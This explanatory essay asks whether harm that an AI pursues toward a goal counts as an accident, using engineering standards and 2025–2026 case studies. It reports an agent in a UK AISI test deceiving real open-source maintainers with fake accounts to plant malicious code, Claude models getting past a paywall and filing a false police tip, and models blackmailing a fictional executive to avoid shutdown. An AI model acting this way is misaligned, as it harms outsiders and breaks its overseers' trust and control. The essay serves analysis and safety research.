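# Can harm that an AI system pursues on purpose count as an accident?

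## What is an accident, and why is the word hard to apply to AI systems that pursue goals?

In safety engineering, an accident is usually an event that causes a loss and that nobody intended. Safety engineers therefore work on collisions, leaks and crashes, and leave sabotage, theft and other deliberate harm to security specialists. This division causes few problems as long as only people have intentions.

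The word "accident" is hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that choose their own steps towards a goal. Such a system can cause harm that none of the people involved wanted, through steps it selected because they brought the goal closer. The harm is unintended from the standpoint of the company that built the system, but anyone who traces how the system came to act will find that it selected its steps, and sometimes planned them, where an accident report would normally describe a broken part or a slip.

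### Event, loss, no intent

*Accident*, a wiki page from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists more than a dozen official definitions. In most of them, an accident is an event that nobody intended and that causes somebody a loss. CENELEC, a European standards body, defines a railway accident as an "unintended event or series of events" that results in death, injury or certain other losses, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition also starts from "any unintended event".

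The event is the least disputed part of the definition of an accident. The European Union's rail safety directive and a Finnish definition both require the event to be sudden, which excludes harm that builds up over years.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of analysing hazards, describes a loss broadly, as involving something of value to the people with a stake in a system. Losses include death and damage, but also a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a ruined reputation. Leveson and Thomas prefer the word "loss" because industries disagree on whether to say accident, mishap or adverse event.

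They also keep a loss apart from a hazard, which is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside it are bad enough. Take a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on how near the next town lies and which way the wind blows. Engineers cannot control the wind, and often not the town either, but they can control the release. The release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss, and prevention works on the hazard. (Looser uses exist. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm.)

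Definitions of an accident differ in how they describe the absence of intent. Some say unintended, some unplanned, and others unwanted or undesired. These words are not interchangeable, since a burglary can be unwanted by the householder but planned by the burglar. A Dutch definition for health care requires only an undesired event. A Romanian glossary of public-order terms describes accidents as sudden events that human activity causes independently of the victim's will, which might include an assault. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, defines an accident as "any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss" but also counts intentional losses, which are the concern of security, as accidents. These statements are consistent if "undesired and unplanned" means undesired and unplanned by the people responsible for the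 system, not by the attacker.

People can also foresee harm without intending it. Canadian and Finnish definitions require an accident to be unexpected, but the computer scientist Peter Ladkin quotes an earlier definition of Leveson's, from 1995, under which an accident is undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". Her definition matches ordinary practice better, since a railway company can predict fairly well how many collisions will happen at its level crossings next year, and each of them will still be an accident.

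### The parties, and what it means for a system to pursue something

When an AI system causes harm, at least two organisations may be involved. The developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use. A hospital that uses a diagnostic program bought from a software firm is a deployer. A company that builds and runs its own chatbot is both developer and deployer.

A system pursues a goal if, among the actions open to it, it tends to select those that lead towards a certain result. A chess program pursues checkmate in this sense, whether or not it has a mind or wants anything.

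Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer wanted it to pursue. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines a misaligned system as one that "pursues unintended objectives". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, as conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and these humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. It matters whose intentions are used, because a system that serves its developer can still work against its users.

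A misaligned system may go a long time without harming anyone, because "misalignment" describes what a system pursues and not an event, as "accident" does. When the system does cause harm, a useful name for the result is "goal-directed harm", meaning harm the developer did not want, caused by actions the system selected because they served its goal.

### How "accident" entered AI safety

A decade ago the word covered nearly the whole subject. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treated the reduction of accident risk as what people usually meant by "AI safety". They defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. A second passage makes clear whose intent they had in mind. A human designer has some objective, perhaps only an informal one, and the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results".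 (The two versions do not quite match, since a designer can expect a result without intending it.)

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective. The designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the system extrapolates badly from the few checks it gets. Or the objective may be fine, but the system learns poorly because of bad data or too weak a model. The paper illustrates each failure with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Some of the robot's mishaps are simple mistakes. It puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with ways to mop, and it tries to wash a pet with soap because it has never encountered one before.

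In other examples, the same robot causes problems without malfunctioning. It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and it switches off its own vision when it is rewarded for an office free of visible mess. An objective that scores only the cleaning gives the vase no weight, so knocking it over is the better action if it saves even a little time. Amodei and colleagues called all of these cases accidents, which was correct under their definition because they judged every case from the designer's point of view. They listed security (what an adversary can do to a system) and abuse (what people can do with one) as separate problems. The label made little difference in these examples because the robot was fictional and the harm was as minor as a broken vase.

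Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become a prevailing approach. Misuse means that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as making fake videos for political disruption. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended. The standard example is a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes.

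They objected that both categories focus attention only on the last step before the harm, and on one agent whose behaviour could be changed, either a malicious user or a careless engineer. Often the harm would have been about as likely with a different person in that position. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. So they added a third perspective, structure, meaning the actors' incentives and their relations with each other.

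Their main example was Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

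The structural perspective fills a real gap. It also covers harms, such as the gradual erosion of privacy, that involve no sudden event and so fail even the first part of the usual definition of an accident. It helps less with the robot and the vase, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe were thinking of people as the agents, and none of their three perspectives has a separate category for a system that itself chooses a harmful way to reach its goal.

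Later writers made a separate category for harm that an AI system pursues on purpose, mostly by narrowing the meaning of "accident". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks as common categories, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds mistakes as a fourth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) keeps "accident" but limits it to unintentional failures that occur despite good intentions and reasonable safety practice, and it places systems that "knowingly act against developer intent" under misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead groups loss of control with ordinary unreliability under "malfunctions", its term for failures to operate as the developer or user intended. A robot that blinds itself to avoid finding mess would therefore have counted as an accident in 2016, but could now count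 as misalignment or a malfunction, depending on the document.

### Where the hard cases lie

Two yes-or-no questions separate the cases that these labels group together. The first is whether a human wanted the harm. The second is whether the system selected its actions because they led to the harm, either as its goal or as a step toward its goal.

A recent incident shows that the second question now matters in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes it in its *Incident Report* (2026). An agent trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used fake identities to press a stranger to accept malicious code, although nobody had instructed it to deceive. The attempt failed because the stranger refused the code.

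| | The system did not select its actions because they led to or through the harm | The system selected its actions because they led to or through the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **No human wanted the harm** | A self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits another vehicle. | **The hard case: in the incident that AISI reported, an agent tries to deceive a real person in order to complete its task.** |
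| **A human wanted the harm** | A fraudster tricks a victim with a synthetic voice that an AI tool produced on request. | An attacker launches a drone that finds and strikes its target without further guidance. |

Almost everyone would call the car crash an accident. The bottom row is misuse, no matter how much the system contributes. The bold cell is hard to call either misuse or an accident, because nobody misused the system and the harmful step was not a slip. AISI describes this kind of conduct as "unintended action", which is accurate in that the institute's staff did not intend it, but leaves open how to describe the agent.

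The vase case falls on the border between the two upper cells. The robot selected a path that ran through the vase, so the breakage is goal-directed harm in the broad sense. But breaking the vase didn't help the robot clean, and the same path would have worked just as well if the vase had been rubber. The attempted deception was different, because the agent's plan depended on the stranger believing in the fake identities. Engineers and philosophers may reasonably disagree about whether that difference should affect the label.

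### Three questions that the word runs together

People who argue about whether such a case is an accident are often answering different questions.

One difficulty is deciding whose intent counts. Amodei and colleagues used the designer's. Safety engineers in general must also consider the intent of outsiders, because they treat a bomb attack on a refinery as a security matter even though the refinery's operator didn't want it. If an outsider's intent can stop an event from counting as an accident, an AI system's choice of a harmful step might do so too, unless there is some reason to treat machines differently. One possible reason is that AI systems have no intentions in the relevant sense. Another is that they do have intentions, but the system is the developer's product, so its choices are features of the design, as a weak brake would be. Someone could accept either argument and reject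 the other.

It is also unclear whether an accident requires the act to be unintended or only the harm. The Uber engineers turned the brake off on purpose but did not want anyone to die. If a deliberate act were enough to rule out an accident, that crash would not count as one, and neither would a large share of industrial disasters, since someone's deliberate decision usually contributed to them. If only intended harm rules out an accident, the crash counts, but AI systems become harder to classify, because showing that a system selected an action is no longer enough and one also has to ask how the harm figured in the selection. Existing definitions do not settle the question, since CENELEC applies "unintended" to the event while others apply it to the death or damage.

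Finally, the right answer may depend on what the classification is for. Someone trying to prevent harm can postpone the question of intent. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to state hazards without regard to their cause, and to leave out words such as "unintended" and "accidental". A court that assigns blame cannot postpone the question, and an insurer has to decide whether the event falls within the terms of a policy.

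Statisticians need a rule that different coders will apply in the same way. Under the codebook of *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders record whether the harm arose from the use that the provider evidently intended or from misuse by a deployer, a user or a third party. Harm from a system's own errors or design counts as within its purpose. The classification depends on the use that led to the harm, "not on whether the system worked". Coders do not judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a question for lawyers.

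## What recorded cases show this kind of harm?

An AI system can do the same damage by mistake or by choice, so the damage alone cannot show which happened. If the system meets an obstacle and finds another route to the same result, it was probably choosing its actions to reach that result. If the harmful conduct stops once it no longer serves the goal, the goal probably caused it. Three cases that AI organisations published in 2025 and 2026 provide very different amounts of this evidence.

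### Fake accounts in a cybersecurity test

The agent that tried to deceive a stranger in AISI's test was Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to learn what they can do, so it had left the internet connected and switched off some safeguards. The instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the data.

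Mythos 5 first tried methods that the instructions allowed, and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that the target system obtained software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked for a project that the system might use. The project it chose belonged to people with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and, posing as a human, urged the project's maintainers to approve it. When an outside developer warned them that the code was malicious, the model used a fake account to vouch for it. When a reviewer pointed out problems, Mythos 5 called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to put the malicious code back. It was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the run's text limit.

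The maintainers never accepted the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm but calls the incident serious. If the maintainers had approved the change, the malicious code could have reached anyone who used their software. Other runs also went wrong. AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

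Much of this would fit into an ordinary accident report. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. Cyber Daily reports that, in AISI's view, tasks with no apparent solution had pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under such conditions. The faulty set-up explains why the model had a reason and an opportunity to leave the test network, but it doesn't explain the fake endorsement, which would have been of no use to a system that had merely strayed out of bounds.

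However, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If that was a sincere error, the case resembles that of a hunter who deliberately shoots at what looks like a deer and kills a person by mistake. In some separate incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, the error had an obvious source, because Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it anyway. In AISI's test, the connection was deliberate, and the model had to work out for itself who the maintainers were.

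Both organisations investigated this by replaying the run. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's version. During a long task, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, for up to 50 turns each time. A simulator supplied realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it whether an attack would harm a real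 person and whether the task allowed one.

After an average of about four edits adding information, most of Mythos 5's answers stated that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16 edits in place, the model still continued the attack in every run. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

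Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's replays of the run. When replayed from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's previous reasoning so that it mentioned a possible risk to real people. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up.

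The two sets of results are compatible, because AISI's replays began when the model was about to submit the code, after it had settled on the attack. Another difference is that, at the early points, Anthropic put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI supplied facts from which the model could have drawn that concern. The replays suggest that a thought about harm can steer Mythos 5 away from a plan it has not yet begun, and that facts about the victim have very little effect once the plan is under way.

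The comparison with the hunter fits poorly here, since a hunter who learns that the deer is a person lowers the gun. But this doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew about the harm and went ahead anyway, because the correct answers came from separate runs in which somebody had asked the question. In the runs where models attacked, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Theories of intention treat disregarding a known harm differently from never considering it.

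The researchers also examined the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument. In one common type, models concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the examiners because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In another, models argued circularly that the exercise must be solvable, so the designers must control the only remaining target. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

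The one-sidedness of the invalid arguments is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was a person, so most arguments for that conclusion would have been sound, and invalid ones would tend to be for the opposite conclusion anyway. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because it would be odd if the model were just reasoning poorly.

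To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the same researchers put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. (GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included statements that the responses it received were fabricated.)

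The reasons for holding back are better evidence of purpose than the rates are. When Claude Opus 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account. So did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never attempted a delivery. A system with a rate of zero may therefore have looked for a way to attack and not found one.

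Newer Anthropic models attacked much less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but AISI cannot rule out that these models were cautious because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. That doubt applies less to Mythos 5, which mentioned the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. A more general weakness is that much of the evidence about reasoning comes from the models' own words, which nobody can fully verify, and all of it comes from cybersecurity tasks.

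### "Unintended" actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much milder conduct, some of it on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. The company called the real-world impact minimal and did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request.

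Press coverage gives more detail on two of the cases. In one, Bot Mutiny reports, Claude was working on an internal statistics project and, without being asked, got past a paywall to collect vote totals from the state of Georgia. It did not access individual voters' records, so the party most likely harmed was whoever charged for the data. In the other, a Claude model being tested used a police form to submit an invented tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and reports that the tip was marked as spam. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

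The paywall case has a clear sign of selection, because the model went around a restriction to get data that was useful for its project. The purpose of the false tip is much less clear. If the model was trying to finish a task that involved filling in forms, it may have invented the details just to fill the fields. It would then have selected submitting the form, but misleading the police would have played no part in its plan. Anthropic's description of the group, a sensitive form submitted when it should not have been, fits that reading but doesn't establish it.

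Anthropic's report on these websites called the actions "unintended", while its report two weeks later called Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test "a severe form of dishonesty". The word "unintended", like AISI's "unintended action", describes only what the staff wanted.

"Dishonesty" describes the model's conduct towards the maintainers. The word normally implies an attempt to make someone believe something false, so it doesn't cover an honest mistake, however harmful. The fake accounts were dishonest, even though AISI and Anthropic did not intend them.

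The difference in viewpoint does not fully explain the wording. The police tip was also a false statement to real people, but it appears under the milder heading. The stronger phrase partly reflects Anthropic's judgement that the AISI incident was more severe than any case in the earlier report, both in how far the model overreached and in how dishonest it was.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

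In those two cases the investigators started from something that had already happened, but experimenters can add or remove the motive and see what changes. Lynch, Wright and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic, did this with 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model played an assistant at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal and access to the company's email. It could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down and replace it that afternoon. Nobody told the model to use the affair.

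Many models threatened to expose the executive unless he called off the shutdown. In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The executive was fictional, so the experiment harmed nobody. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but recommended it anyway as the most effective option.

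The control conditions are the best evidence of selection in any of the three cases. When the company's plans no longer conflicted with the model's goal and nobody threatened to replace it, blackmail almost vanished, apart from a few instances from Google's models. By contrast, a slip, such as an email program attaching the wrong file, happens whether or not it helps the program.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. They had closed off gentler options and placed the threat and the secret close together, which may have made blackmail unusually salient. Language models learn by continuing text, and blackmail is a likely continuation of a story that introduces an affair and a shutdown on the same afternoon. Anthropic later gave a similar explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as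 saying it believes the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

This criticism clearly undermines applying the 96% to real offices, but its effect on the evidence of purpose is less clear. The control scenario was just as artificial and produced almost no blackmail, so artificiality alone can't be the cause. But removing the threat also removed the plot, so a model that was only completing a familiar story would have behaved well in the control scenario too. Another result counts against the storytelling explanation. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If it had only been continuing a story, the opposite pattern would be more likely. However, the researchers did not randomly assign runs to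 these two groups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Later models reportedly did better in tests. AI Directory's *Anthropic says scary AI stories led Claude to mimic blackmail in tests* reports Anthropic's statement that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 "never engage in blackmail" during testing. Yet when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it declined to publish full results for a suite of such extreme scenarios. In a passage Willison quotes, the company explained that the model's output had often included remarks that it was being tested, and that the company did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative of real situations. The same doubt applies to the newer models in AISI's evaluation.

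The blackmail experiments also differ from the AISI incident in what the model was pursuing. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic describes agentic misalignment as a model pursuing "its own motivation against a user's instructions", for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Mythos 5 may not meet that description, since it was apparently trying to finish the job AISI had given it, though by means the testers would have rejected. Both kinds of conduct can produce goal-directed harm, but a developer who looks only for systems with aims of their own would miss the kind seen in the AISI incident, which came closest to hurting a real person.

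| Case | What it shows about purpose | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake accounts in AISI's test** | Mythos 5 adapted its approach after each setback, and information that the maintainer was real did not stop it. | Whether it took the harm into account while attacking, or would act this way outside cybersecurity tasks. |
| **Paywall around vote totals** | Claude went around a restriction in order to reach data. | Whether it registered that the restriction was one it ought to respect. |
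| **False tip to the Philadelphia police** | A Claude model submitted invented information to a real police force. | Whether misleading the police served any goal. |
| **Blackmail of a fictional executive** | Blackmail was common when the model had a motive and almost absent when it had none. | How often models would do this in a real workplace, or whether they were completing a familiar story. |

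## How do engineering standards use intent to separate safety from security?

Engineering standards use the word "unintended" to distinguish accidents, as AISI and Anthropic did, but few specify whose intent counts. This omission is harmless when only equipment such as a pump or valve can fail, but it matters when somebody other than the operator can act on purpose. The nuclear industry, which has to guard against both leaks and saboteurs, has long known this.

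### Two tests in one nuclear glossary

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines an accident as "any unintended event", including operating errors and equipment failures, whose actual or potential consequences are not negligible for safety. The definition doesn't specify whose intent counts, so taken literally, it excludes any event that anyone intended.

For reporting and analysis, the IAEA defines an "event" as any occurrence "unintended by the operator", and it expressly includes "deliberate action on the part of others". If a saboteur cuts a cooling line, that is an event because the operator did not intend it, even though the saboteur did.

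A table under the same entry sorts incidents by cause. Accidents are in the category for unintentional causes. The category for intentional causes contains unauthorised acts, both malicious and non-malicious, with sabotage and theft as examples. The saboteur's intent does count in this table, so the cut cooling line is an incident but not an accident.

A note in the glossary nevertheless calls the definition of an event "identical in essence" to that of an accident. If that were strictly true, sabotage would be an accident. The inconsistency probably arose because the IAEA compiled the glossary from definitions that its safety and security programmes had already published. The IAEA acknowledges that some terms still need reconciling, particularly in security, and warns that the vocabulary of event reporting doesn't match that of the safety standards. So the glossary isn't evidence of a considered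 theory about whose intent matters. Still, each test suits a different job. An analyst who collects reports wants to hear about everything the operator didn't mean to happen, while a manager who divides work between engineers and guards needs to know whether somebody caused an event on purpose.

Suppose that an AI agent scheduling maintenance at a nuclear plant disables an alarm because alarms lower its performance score. This is an event, since the operator didn't intend it. Its place in the table depends on whether the agent's selection counts as an intentional cause. If it does, disabling the alarm belongs with the unauthorised, non-malicious acts, because the agent had no permission to do it and wasn't aiming to hurt anyone. If it doesn't, the case is an accident. Either way, the agent is hard to describe as an adversary, because the IAEA defines an adversary as "any individual" who performs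 or attempts a malicious act.

### Railways, machinery, cars and weapons

Other industries mostly leave deliberate acts to another standard. The railway standards EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 are the clearest example in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, by Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues. They mention security as a possible part of a system's dependability but exclude it from their scope, apart from protection against unauthorised access.

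IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic control systems on which safety depends, goes a little further by recommending that analysts examine reasonably foreseeable threats from "malevolent or unauthorized action". It refers them to a security standard, IEC 62443, for guidance. The wording includes unauthorised actions as well as malevolent ones, and an AI agent that works around a restriction has taken an unauthorised action whether or not anyone can show that it meant harm.

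Hänninen and colleagues found no mention of security in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. The 2018 edition added guidance on how safety and cybersecurity teams should work together, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, has covered vehicle cybersecurity since 2021. So carmakers still use one standard for malfunctions and another for attacks.

This division can hide hazards. Hänninen and colleagues studied a system of vehicles that carry material through an underground mine, some driven remotely from the surface. They analysed its hazards under a machinery safety standard, then widened the analysis to include intentional misuse and sabotage. They quite easily found new hazards and new routes to hazardous states. The first analysis had missed these because their root causes did not count as failures.

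A safety analysis could also miss an AI system's choice of a harmful route, because every component may be working. Adding attackers to the analysis might not catch it either. Hänninen and colleagues offer a deliberately incomplete list of actors as a guide, which includes hackers, competitors, litigants and the press, but no software that pursues a goal.

The US Department of Defense's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, applies intent to the harm rather than the event that causes it. It defines a "mishap" as an event that results in unintentional death, injury, illness or damage. The event itself may be deliberate, and the standard expressly includes environmental damage from planned events. A Venezuelan road safety glossary, listed by Fraunhofer, similarly excludes intentional injuries and damage but not intentional acts.

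Malice is a stricter condition than either of these. In *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, a paper about critical computer systems such as railway signalling, Schön (2010) limits the term cybercrime to human action intended to cause harm. Dangerous behaviour from any other source is a safety matter, such as hardware failures, environmental disturbances and involuntary human errors. Harm that an AI system pursues on purpose would then be a safety matter by default, because no human intended it, although it resembles none of these examples.

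| Definition or rule | Whose intent counts | Intent about what | Is malice needed to take a case out of safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IAEA, "accident"** | Not stated | The event | No. Any intention appears to be enough. |
| **IAEA, "event"** | The operator's | The occurrence | Malice by others makes no difference, because their deliberate acts are included. |
| **IAEA, table of incidents** | Whoever caused the incident | The act | No. Non-malicious unauthorised acts also sit outside "accidents". |
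| **CENELEC, railway accident** | Not stated | The event or series of events | No |
| **IEC 61508, security threats** | Whoever acts | The action | No. Unauthorised action is enough to call for a security analysis. |
| **MIL-STD-882E, "mishap"** | Not stated | The death, injury or damage | No, but the harm itself must be intended. |
| **Schön's division** | A human's | The harm | Yes |

If an agent deliberately breaks a rule and causes harm it did not want, the event could therefore fall outside the nuclear table's accident category but still count as a mishap under the American military definition.

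### Deliberate acts without malice

Computer scientists worked out the difference between deliberate and malicious acts in more detail, because so many software problems begin with a decision that seemed sensible at the time. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the standard account. They call the cause of a problem a fault. A fault may put part of the system into a wrong state, called an error, and an error may lead to a failure, in which users receive incorrect service. They classify faults from eight viewpoints with two options each, and consider 31 of the 256 resulting combinations likely.

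Human-made faults are first classified by objective. A fault is malicious if somebody introduces it to harm the system, and non-malicious otherwise. Non-malicious faults include mistakes, which people make without being aware of them, and bad decisions, which are deliberate choices that turn out to be wrong. For example, a developer may leave out a protection to save money or keep a program fast, or an operator may break a procedure to get through a situation that nobody foresaw.

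Avižienis and colleagues report that people usually regard both mistakes and bad decisions as accidental, provided nobody had a malicious objective. On this view, a deliberate decision can count as accidental, at least when a human makes it. The exception is that some very harmful decisions come from people or organisations that lack the competence for the job, and the taxonomy classes these as incompetence faults instead. It may take a board of inquiry or a court to decide whether a fault was accidental or due to incompetence.

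The taxonomy fits AISI's own part in the fake-accounts incident well. Leaving the internet connected and switching off safeguards were deliberate, non-malicious choices, while the instruction that ruled out the intended route to the data was a mistake. The model's conduct is harder to classify. If its choices are features of a product, the fault lies in how people trained and configured it, and the harm can still count as accidental.

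The model's act itself most closely matches that of an operator who breaks a procedure to overcome an unforeseen obstacle. The match may not hold, because Avižienis and colleagues describe this operator as someone who has not realised the possible damage, while Mythos 5 kept attacking in replays even after researchers had supplied facts showing that the maintainer was real. The taxonomy has no obvious category for a person or AI system that recognises the harm, does not seek it and goes ahead anyway.

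The classification also depends on which system is meant. For the maintainers, the system was their software project, and Mythos 5 was outside it, trying to get in. The taxonomy calls such outsiders intruders, defined as "malicious entities (humans and other systems)" that try to exceed their authority and, among other things, alter how a system works. An intruder therefore need not be human, although the only non-human example given is malicious software, which normally has a malicious author.

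Whether Mythos 5 was malicious in this sense depends on which description is used. Avižienis and colleagues describe a malicious objective in one place as harming the system and in another as altering its functioning. The model clearly tried to alter the project's software to get the data it was seeking, but there is no sign that it aimed to harm the project.

They foresaw that machines might one day be hard to classify under the scheme. They mentioned unexpected "emergent properties" as a future challenge and gave the example of HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but did not assign HAL a class.

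### The direction of the harm

Another way to separate safety from security is by what is harming what. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) aims to expose hidden differences in how people use "safety" and "security". It compares definitions from power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and reports inconsistencies and overlaps.

SEMA combines two distinctions, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental. As Karanikas (2018) summarizes it, security risks are malicious and threaten the system from its environment, while safety risks are accidental and arise from the system itself. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on translating the two terms into Chinese, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby separate safety from security only by the direction of harm. For them, safety concerns harm the system does to its environment,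 and security concerns harm the environment does to the system.

Crossing the two distinctions produces two familiar cases and two that are easy to overlook.

| | The environment harms the system | The system harms its environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | Hackers shut down a power station. This is the usual core of security. | An employee opens a valve at a chemical plant to poison the town. |
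| **Accidental** | Lightning disables a railway signal. | A pipeline leaks into a river. This is the usual core of safety. |

Goal-directed harm normally belongs in the right-hand column, because the AI system harms somebody outside it. By Bloomfield and Rushby's test, that makes it a safety problem whatever the system intended. SEMA also requires choosing a row, and neither fits well. Calling the harm "accidental" ignores the fact that the system selected the harmful step, and calling it "malicious" suggests a wish to hurt that the evidence doesn't show.

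Using direction to separate the two also has difficulties, because some attacks cause harm in both directions. Hänninen and colleagues describe a disgruntled former employee in Queensland, Australia, who hacked a water treatment facility and spilled nearly a million litres of raw sewage into local waterways and parks. The environment harmed the system, which then harmed the environment. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, classify the start of such a chain as a security failure and its end as a safety failure.

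That solution works less well when the AI system starts the chain. AISI and the maintainers drew the boundary of "the system" in different places, and neither was wrong. For AISI, the test agent was the system and the software project was part of its environment, so the attack went from the system to its environment. For the maintainers, the project was the system and the attack came from outside it, so they would have been right to call it a security incident.

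Harm can also stay inside the system boundary. The cleaning robot that switches off its own vision damages part of itself, and an AI agent that disables its own monitoring similarly damages part of the company that runs it. If the monitoring is part of the system, disabling it doesn't count as harm to the environment. Classifying the monitoring as environment avoids this problem but puts the safeguard outside the system it is meant to guard.

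### Why engineers drew the line

The distinction between safety and security has probably lasted because unintended failures and deliberate attacks behave differently, and engineers need different mathematics to deal with each.

Qi and colleagues explain that accidental risks tend to stay fairly stable once they are identified. With enough records, an engineer can estimate how often each kind of fault occurs and design for the likely ones, although rare surprises remain. Attackers change their methods in response to defences, so past frequencies are much less useful for predicting attacks. An attacker who controls the input may also be able to trigger a flaw every time, even if chance would trigger it only once in a million uses.

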